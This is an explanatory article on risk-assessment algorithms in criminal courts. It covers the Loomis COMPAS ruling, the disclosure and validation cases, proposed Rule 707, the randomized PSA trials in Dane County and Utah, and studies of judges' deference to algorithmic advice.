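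The presentence report included COMPAS bar charts that put Loomis at high risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violence. It also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and "the risk assessment tools". The judge imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

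Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. The judge refused, saying that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own view and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

### The three due process claims

Loomis mainly argued that the secret formula violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices accepted that he had this right but thought the comparison imperfect, because Loomis and his judge had the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions with his answers, including one that recorded 12 previous arrests. He could check those answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

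A defendant needs to see the weights as well as the answers to challenge a score fully. Suppose Loomis had really had ten arrests. He could have had the number corrected, but he couldn't have told the judge whether the correction would lower his score by two points or not at all. He also couldn't argue that the formula gives too much weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, because he didn't know what weight they got. COMPAS uses far more than 21 questions, so the answers Loomis saw may not have covered everything that affected his score. He and the judge were on an equal footing only in the sense that neither could examine the calculation.

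Loomis also claimed that a score built on group data had denied him an individualized sentence. His expert witness compared COMPAS to the way car insurers sort drivers into risk groups. Wisconsin's corrections department warned its staff that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The justices agreed that letting the score decide the sentence would raise a due process problem, but they thought that using it as one factor among several gave the judge more complete information.

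This part of the ruling is easier to defend, because judges who predict from experience also generalise from other defendants, and they do it without writing anything down. The ruling is weaker where it relies on judges to disregard a score that doesn't fit the person. The justices noted that the department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, but judges will find it hard to identify the right cases without knowing which factors the score already includes. A judge who raises her estimate of the risk because a defendant is young may be counting youth twice.

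The third claim concerned gender. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that the formula treated being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it scored everyone the same way and then compared men with men and women with women. The justices decided that using gender makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender.

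The Broward County figures support the justices' premise, since the scores there overstated the risk for women when officials ignored sex. But the justices approved a calculation they had not seen. They also did not decide a stronger argument, equal protection, because Loomis had not raised it. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court had struck down a rule that let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men, even though the state offered statistics to justify it.

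### Does a warning help?

The ruling sets three limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits, together with five cautions:

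- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
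- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. Judges may still use a score to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, or whether someone is safe to supervise in the community. But if the judge decides that supervision isn't safe, the offender goes to prison, a decision the score was not supposed to determine. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify this in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely on" it. An appeal court has little chance of telling the two apart. In this case the sentencing judge had named the tool among his reasons for ruling out probation, and the justices accepted his later assurance that it had made no difference. Very few defendants will win a challenge if such an assurance is enough to defeat it.

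The duty to give independent reasons is the most useful part of the ruling, because an appeal court can at least check whether those reasons would support the sentence by themselves.

In its cautions, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin asked more of trial judges than it could do itself. The justices wrote in a footnote that they were "not in a position to evaluate" the scientific reliability of the research they discussed. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, recalled that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, though she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

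Even judges who heed these warnings get no guidance from them on what to do. For example, a judge who reads the caution about minority offenders might reasonably respond by treating a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 6. In Broward County that would have made the forecast worse, because the higher-risk scores were already slightly too low for Black defendants. The racial gap was in the false positive rate, which a judge cannot correct by adjusting one person's score. She would need figures for her own court to use the caution well, and Wisconsin had none.

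*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the *Loomis* ruling failed to protect due process. *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2016) notes that the tool's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review the ruling. The Court sought the federal government's views and then declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). The ruling therefore binds only Wisconsin, and other states can give scores more power. ProPublica reports that a Louisiana law now lets a tool called TIGER block thousands of prisoners from early release. TIGER uses factors that prisoners cannot change and does not account for their efforts at rehabilitation.

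### What the defence needs to see

"Transparency" is too vague a demand, because a defence lawyer may need several different things:

| What the defence gets | What it can do with it |
|---|---|
| Notice that a score exists and how the court will use it | Prepare an answer and find an expert |
| The inputs | Correct false or outdated entries |
| The method, meaning the weights and cut-offs | Calculate what a correction would change, or attack a weight |
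| Validation data | Show that the tool predicts badly in this court or for people like the defendant |

Loomis had notice and at least some of the inputs to his score. In Kansas, a judge used John Walls's Level of Service Inventory-Revised assessment to set the conditions of his probation but refused to let him see it. Walls argued that this was an abuse of discretion and denied him due process. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated his sentence and sent the case back. The opinion is unpublished and so has little force as precedent, but it is consistent with *Loomis*, where the justices upheld the sentence partly because the defendant had seen his answers.

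The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, shows why seeing the inputs is not enough to challenge a score. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar, described it in a 2017 op-ed that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The parole board turned Rodríguez down in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, and Wexler attributes the refusal to a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the inputs. When he went back to the board the next year, the score was unchanged, and without the weights he couldn't explain how the mistake had affected it. On the reasoning in *Loomis*, he had enough information to challenge the score. If the board had used the PSA, which has a published points table, he could have worked out the correct score himself.

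Fordham Law News (2023) reported that Martha Rayner, a law professor at Fordham, had written an op-ed criticising the lack of transparency around the New York parole board's version of COMPAS.

### Trade secrets and readable formulas

Northpointe defends secrecy on commercial grounds, because a formula costs money to develop and a company that has to publish it may lose business to competitors who copy it. That interest is legitimate, but Rodríguez was not a competitor, and protecting the formula from competitors doesn't explain why a defendant's lawyer should not see it in confidence. Courts can issue a protective order that lets the defence examine a secret but forbids passing it on. Wexler replies that vendors often refuse disclosure even on those terms, in criminal proceedings and parole hearings where a person's freedom is at stake.

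Governments also have more power to obtain disclosure than the court cases suggest. When Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, it could have made disclosure a condition of the contract, an option defendants don't have.

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who co-wrote the 2018 critique of COMPAS's secrecy, argues that courts should use only formulas that people can read. A published points table helps every defendant, including those who can't afford the expert they would need to benefit from a protective order. She also rejects the common compromise of keeping an opaque model and adding software to explain its results. The explanation is a second, simpler model. If it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original, and where it disagrees, it gives the defendant a false account of the decision. This is a problem for any right to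 an explanation, including the one in the EU's AI Act.

Rudin's case depends on readable formulas being about as accurate as secret ones, and for recidivism the evidence is fairly good. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. Rudin and several colleagues later used the Broward County data to produce a rule that is short enough to memorise and was close to COMPAS in accuracy. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everybody else.

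Pavel Horn, who is 24 and has a short record, could check in a few seconds that this rule predicts no arrest for him. A readable rule can still be unfair, and this one openly treats young men differently from young women. But a defendant who wanted to bring Loomis's gender claim against it could see exactly how the rule uses gender.

### Who has to prove that the tool works?

A readable formula and correct inputs do not show that a tool works for a particular group of people. Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner in Canada, brought the leading case on this problem. He is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and he challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess his risk of reoffending and potential for violence. He argued that nobody had shown the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

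Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada declared that the service had breached that duty. Ewert won by seven votes to two, meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018) reported. The service had known about the doubts over its psychological tests for years. The Yellowhead Institute (2018), an Indigenous-led research centre, notes that the service promised research in 2005 and never completed it.

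According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not have to prove that they were biased. In *Loomis*, the state also lacked a validation study for Wisconsin, and the justices responded by ordering a warning. Both courts accepted that the information must be accurate, but the failure to check it counted against the authorities in Canada and against the defendant in Wisconsin.

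The Canadian approach seems better, because only the authority has the records needed for a proper study. But it is limited as a precedent, because Ewert won under a statute about prisons, lost his claims under Canada's constitutional charter of rights, and received a declaration rather than a new assessment.

### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal trials, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule doesn't clearly cover AI output presented without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

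The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 standard to such output. The committee published a first draft in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Many commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The revised draft of May 2026 covers "artificial intelligence" instead and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

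The note attached to the draft covers most of what Loomis lacked. Under the note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works. If nobody can explain a system's output, judges should usually exclude it unless an expert can show that its error rate is low, for example with validation studies. COMPAS scores would be hard to admit on either ground, because the system's weights are secret and its accuracy is modest.

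Supporters such as the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 was sufficient and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule until it had heard from technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled an October symposium to consider whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By late 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described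 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The rule covers evidence at trial in federal courts, so adopting it would not have helped Loomis and would not help Horn with either of his risk scores. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the reliability test for expert evidence, but the Wisconsin justices declined to consider the argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The federal rules contain the same exception and extend it to bail.

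## What changed when judges were given risk scores?

When researchers gave judges risk scores in some cases and withheld them in others, the scores changed some decisions, but the gains that early simulations suggested have not appeared. Courts adopted the scores, and defendants challenge them, on the assumption that they affect what judges do. Courts also hoped that judges who saw the scores would detain fewer people needlessly and release fewer who go on to offend.

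### What the simulations promised

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulation suggested courts could cut crime (mainly missed court hearings) by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%, if they released defendants in the model's order of risk.

The judges seemed to have particular trouble assessing the riskiest defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Among high-risk defendants, they were most likely to release those whose current charge was minor. The additional people whom stricter judges detained came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the top.

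Like the accuracy studies of the PSA and COMPAS, any such comparison runs into the selective labels problem: nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Kleinberg's team avoided much of this problem because the court assigned cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. The researchers know how all 90 of the lenient judge's released defendants behaved, so they can use the model to pick the ten riskiest for detention and look at the 80 who remain. If fewer of those 80 missed court than of the 80 the strict judge released, the model's choices were better than the strict judge's. This method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so the team tested a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

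In a later, more cautious reanalysis, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and that an algorithm would improve on their decisions where they made those mistakes. Whether the algorithm should replace all the judges' decisions depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

The simulation also treated the model's decision as final. A real judge receives the score as advice and can ignore it, so the simulated gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

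### The Dane County trial

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomised trial of the PSA's effect on judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but printed it only if the case number was even. A court commissioner, who handles first hearings there, then chose between a signature bond and cash bail.

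Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, using about 40% of the trial's cases. They compared the commissioner's decisions with the recommendation that the county's grid derived from the PSA scores:

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
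| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| PSA recommended cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The commissioner reached the recommended result in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation, so most of the agreement was not due to its influence. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the PSA followed it.) Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. It did not make the commissioner harsher or more lenient overall, since the cash bail rate was about 25% either way, but it changed which defendants had to pay.

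To judge whether these decisions were better, the researchers defined two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested again, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind, but random assignment means that the cases with and without the PSA should contain the same share of people who would have behaved on a signature bond. If more of these people got signature bonds when the commissioner saw the PSA, fewer of them must have got cash bail, by the same amount.

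In the counts that Imai and colleagues published from an earlier version of the data, for example, signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3% when the commissioner saw the PSA. Signature bonds followed by no new arrest rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by 0.7 points. In total, there were just under two fewer mistakes per 100 cases, which could easily be chance. With the updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests.

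The researchers also asked what would have happened if the county had always followed the PSA. The PSA would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, and many more of those orders would have been unnecessary than under the commissioner, especially for non-white defendants. For violent arrests, the PSA alone made more mistakes in total than the commissioner did. Even when the researchers treated one missed offender as 100 times as bad as one unnecessary bail order, the comparison became inconclusive and did not favour the PSA alone. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the commissioner.

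The statistical meaning of "mistake" here doesn't quite match the legal one. Wisconsin lets a commissioner set bail only at the amount needed to make the defendant return to court, according to the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). Yet the county's grid also recommended cash bail for defendants with a high new-arrest score. A commissioner who gave such a defendant a signature bond may have applied the law correctly, even if the police later arrested the defendant again.

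*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when he didn't. But the PSA did not significantly change new arrests (28% of defendants with the PSA and 27% without it), missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

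### One commissioner

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of the trial's hearings, according to Greiner and colleagues, though published discussions of the trial often refer to "judges". The trial is therefore good evidence about how Hanson used the PSA but much weaker evidence about judges in general. More of his cases would make the estimate of his behaviour more precise but couldn't show whether a less experienced or more trusting judge would have reacted differently.

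Hanson also told the researchers that as he got used to the PSA, he got better at guessing what it would have shown in cases where he didn't have it. If he was right, the two groups of cases differed less than intended, and the trial would understate the PSA's effect. He looked mainly at the score for missed hearings, the record behind it and whether the defendant had another case pending. He paid less attention to the grid's recommendation, which he doubted was based on evidence, and little to the violence flag. The table above therefore measures his agreement with a recommendation he didn't much use.

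He still liked the tool and called it the best he had. When the researchers asked how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new crimes or jail time, he replied, "I'd be astonished." Courts that rely on feedback from users could be misled, because a judge may feel that a tool has improved his decisions when it hasn't changed their results.

The PSA probably matters most when a judge is undecided. In May 2018 another commissioner, Brian Asmus, heard the case of a man with one missed court date and three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them for attacking his fiancée. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond. PBS Wisconsin followed the case. The man came to court two months later with no new offences, and the recommendation looked right, but a little more than two months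 after that he broke the promise he had made under the bond.

Neither side had much chance to contest a score at the hearings. Each hearing took three to seven minutes, and the prosecutor and defence lawyer usually got the printout only minutes before the session began. Even when staff had it ready the day before, the county had no system for sending it to the lawyers. Hanson often asked them why they disagreed with the PSA, which is good practice, but they had little time to prepare an answer.

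He also usually mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the bail decision, but a defendant who hears in open court that he is "high risk" might behave differently as a result. This effect is probably small, though the researchers can't rule it out.

Dane County extended the PSA to all eligible defendants in custody before the final results of its randomized study were presented. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all of these defendants from 3 January 2020. The final results were presented in January 2024, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

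### Why the results did not improve

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA doesn't separate people by risk well enough. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, those scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those scored as low risk.

The other explanation is that bail makes little difference. For example, the researchers estimated that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. The commissioner's choice between the two would not affect whether the other 95% misbehaved. If so, even a perfect risk score could have changed the outcome for only about one defendant in twenty, and the PSA is far from perfect.

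This second explanation is more troubling for the whole approach, because a better formula wouldn't help. It also means courts should be slow to conclude from the trial that risk scores never work, because a score might be more useful for a decision with a larger effect, such as who gets a reminder of the hearing date or help with transport.

### The Utah trial

The same research group ran a larger trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from it. Judges worked alone from electronic files when they first decided whether to release a defendant, who wasn't present, and no lawyer spoke. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the police about the arrest, any criminal records they chose to look up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA.

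Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA. When it recommended release, they still required cash bail in about 72% of cases if they could see the recommendation and about 80% if they could not. Such disagreements made up 46.1% of all cases in the half of the trial with the PSA and 52.7% in the half without it.

The two trials look like this side by side, with "release" meaning that the defendant did not have to pay bail:

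| | Dane County, PSA withheld | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA withheld | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge chose release | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The PSA recommended release for about the same share of people in both places. It looked harsh in Dane County and lenient in Utah because the Dane County commissioner was more lenient than the Utah judges. The defendants and the local grids also differ, so the table can't show which court was right. Agreement between decisions and the PSA's recommendations rose by about six percentage points in both trials, although the Utah judges had much less other information. The changes in decisions cancelled out in Dane County but increased releases by about five percentage points in Utah.

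Because of the selective labels problem, raw rearrest rates can't show whether the judges' decisions were better than the PSA's recommendations. In the Utah cases without the PSA, 14.0% of the people who got cash bail against the PSA's recommendation were rearrested within two years, compared with 17.4% of those whom judges released against it. This difference doesn't show that the judges detained the wrong people. Some of those who got cash bail stayed in jail for part of that time, where they couldn't be rearrested, and the judges may have known things about them that the PSA didn't include.

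Whether the PSA helped therefore depends, in Imai and colleagues' analysis, on how much harm a court attributes to cash bail. The more harm it does, the more their results favour showing the PSA to judges, mainly because judges who saw it required bail less often. Requiring bail less often is a real benefit if unnecessary bail is a serious wrong, as the presumption of innocence suggests. But it is a different benefit from more accurate prediction, and a court could get it more directly by changing its bail rules.

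### Evidence from courts without a trial

Most of the evidence comes from non-randomised studies of courts that adopted a risk tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis in which Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 such studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If half of all defendants went to jail before the tool was adopted, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team rated the overall evidence as weak.

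Dane County shows how such a bias can arise. In July 2016, less than a year before it introduced the PSA, the county brought forward the first hearing for people in custody, which cut the average wait from more than 65 hours to about 48. It also began sending text reminders of court dates and made drug tests optional. A study that compared jail time or missed hearings before and after the PSA was introduced would have credited it with the effects of these reforms. The randomised trial found that the PSA had no effect on jail time or missed hearings.

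Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This simulation is less reliable than Kleinberg's because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

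Virginia's judges often departed from the tool, and its influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment were linked to departures toward leniency. Being Black was linked to a longer sentence. Overrides are meant to protect defendants from bad scores, but here they may have introduced a bias that the tool didn't have. A court that allows overrides should therefore record the defendant's race with each one and check for bias.

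Some judges seem to override algorithms well. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who received algorithmic recommendations, and found that some did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers looked in the case reports for details the algorithm hadn't used. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct.

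Both kinds of judge used information that the tool lacked, as defenders of human discretion say they should, but they differed in whether that information was any good. The finding is tentative because it covers only 62 judges, but it suggests that a court could tell its judges which reasons for overriding the tool have turned out to be sound. Judges would first have to write their reasons down.

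### What a judge needs to know

A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does nothing, but a judge considering bail needs to know what bail would change. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" for this purpose. They sort defendants into four groups, much as the work on principal fairness does, according to whether police would rearrest them after release and after cash bail. People in the "backlash" group would be rearrested only because of bail, such as someone who can't pay, loses his job while in jail and then steals.

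Imagine two sets of 100 defendants, A and B:

| Group | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given cash bail? | Number in A | Number in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 60 | 60 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 25 | 5 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 5 | 25 |

If the court releases everyone, police rearrest 30 people in each set, so an accurate risk score is the same for both. Requiring cash bail from everyone halves rearrests in A to 15 (the backlash and hopeless groups) but raises them to 35 in B.

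Bail also harms people, so whether it is right for set A depends on how much weight the court gives that harm. Say the court counts each rearrest as a harm of 1 and each bail order as a harm of 0.1. In A, the total harm is 30 with release and 25 with bail (15 from the rearrests and 10 from the orders), so bail is better. If each bail order counts as 0.2, the total with bail is 35 and release is better. In B, bail is worse than release whatever weight the court gives a bail order. The framework also lets a court add a penalty for "regret", for example when it requires bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

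Nobody can tell which group Pavel Horn belongs to, but the basic calculation needs only the two totals for people like him (30 and 15 in set A), which researchers can estimate from past cases. They must assume that, among people with the same information on file, no hidden factor both influenced the judge's choice between bail and release and predicts rearrest. This assumption is plausible in Utah, where the researchers had the documents the judges saw. It would be harder to defend in Dane County, where lawyers added facts at the hearing.

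So far the triage score is a method for evaluating decisions, and no court has a version to use. It would also bring back the problem of who sets the cut-offs, and make it more visible. Imai and colleagues write that decision-makers should choose the costs to reflect "their own value system". That is reasonable advice for a hospital or a charity, but in a court it would mean that Horn's release could depend on how much weight a particular judge, or a ministry's supplier, gives to a week in jail. The legislature should set these costs, or at least the courts should in published rules, so that Horn's lawyer can argue about them.

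## Do judges and lawyers defer too much to machines?

In the American field trials, judges often departed from the risk tool's advice, so they don't follow software blindly. But a judge who rejects a third of a tool's advice may still accept it in the cases where it is wrong. Researchers have to test this by observing how people respond to bad advice, and so far they have mostly done so with members of the public.

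### How automation bias arises

Suppose one of the missed hearings on Pavel Horn's record is a clerk's mistake, and a letter in the court file shows that the court had moved the hearing. The judge sees a high score and a recommendation for cash bail. She may never open the file, because the software seems to have done that work for her. She may read the letter but give it little weight because she assumes the score already reflects it. Or she may believe the letter and follow the score anyway, because a decision that matched the recommendation will be easier to defend if Horn disappears.

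Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe the first of these habits as a shortcut that saves people from searching for other information. They cite a medical study in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for a patient. The worry about blame is separate. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy write in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that officials use algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, and that ethicists fear officials will over-rely on them to avoid punishment for departing from the advice. A judge who defers for that reason isn't mistaken about the facts, so better information wouldn't change her decision.

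Automation bias also differs from anchoring, in which people start from the first figure they see and adjust too little. Anchoring doesn't require trust in the source. A judge who would have put Horn's risk at 30% might settle on 45% after first reading "60%", even if she thinks the tool is worthless. The two biases are hard to separate in practice because public bodies usually show officials the software's assessment at the start.

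Some deference is justified. If a tool predicts missed hearings better than a judge does, she will make fewer mistakes by following it, unless she knows something relevant that it doesn't take into account. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. Judges could also make worse predictions by relying too little on a good tool.

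### What a test needs

A judge's rate of agreement with a tool is a poor measure of whether she defers too much. Suppose a tool gives advice in 100 cases and is wrong in 20. One judge follows the 80 correct recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another follows all 20 wrong recommendations and 60 of the correct ones. Both agree with the tool 80% of the time, but the first judge is right in all 100 cases and the second is right in only 60.

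A test of whether people defer too much needs cases in which the machine is wrong and the person has enough information to notice. It also needs a comparison group that judges the same cases without the advice, since people make mistakes on their own. No single case can prove a risk score wrong, so some researchers invent cases with a known answer, which makes the test clearer but less realistic.

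The design of an experiment can also affect how much judges defer. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out a model in which a judge becomes more responsive to a tool when she sees its advice in a larger share of her cases. If judges behave this way, an experiment that shows them the advice in half their cases will understate how much they would defer if they saw it in every case.

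### Experiments on judges, lawyers and law students

The best experiment on sitting judges is by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*. They asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to read one of four versions of a drug case and choose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Some judges also received risk information, which was the same for both defendants. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study, gives the probability that judges chose jail or prison:

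| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The same information made judges about 15 percentage points more likely to lock up the poorer defendant and about 15 points less likely to lock up the richer one. In a court with equal numbers of each, the overall incarceration rate would have stayed at about 53%, and anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that the scores had no effect.

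Skeem and her colleagues suggest that judges without a score treated poverty as a partial excuse, while seeing a score prompted other judges to treat it as a sign of future crime. This explanation fits the figures, though the experiment didn't test it directly. They also warn that they chose a borderline case, where irrelevant facts can most influence a sentence, and that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms, where judges have more evidence.

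The judges seem to have interpreted the same risk information differently depending on the defendant. If they had simply deferred to it, the sentences for both defendants should have moved in the same direction, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense.

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader group of 1,019 people, including police officers, paralegals and lawyers. Only 2.8%, fewer than 30 people, had experience as judges. The participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate, which the researchers attributed at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of ordinary people, and could revise their own.

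The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who first says 40%, sees advice of 60% and changes to 45% has moved a quarter of the way, so the advice gets a weight of 0.25. Most participants (79%) gave the advice a weight below 0.5. Participants gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, but the distance between the final estimate and the advice did not differ significantly between the two.

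Participants' opinions of algorithms poorly predicted whether they followed the advice. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed their estimates to match the algorithm's completely. Another called algorithms "good" and ignored the advice. A court will therefore learn little about whether its judges rely on a tool by asking them whether they trust it.

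In another of the team's experiments, participants sentenced a defendant for conspiracy to transport cocaine. The guideline range was 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended two. Participants stayed closer to that recommendation when it came from a prosecutor or probation officer than when it came from a judge or an algorithm. Courts have long deferred to people in this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail hearings in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who relies on software should therefore sometimes be compared with a judge who relies on another person's advice, rather than with one who thinks independently.

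Kennedy and colleagues measured how far people changed their judgments, but not whether the changes improved accuracy, so their results can't show that anyone deferred too much. But the results are evidence against the idea that legal professionals are generally averse to algorithms.

There is less evidence on prosecutors. *Algorithms and Legal Decisions* (2025) registers a planned experiment in which all public prosecutors in the Czech Republic were to recommend sentences in hypothetical theft cases. The researchers planned to study how prosecutors respond when a risk score is public. This would usefully test the blame explanation, because a prosecutor who follows a score more closely when others can see it is probably protecting herself.

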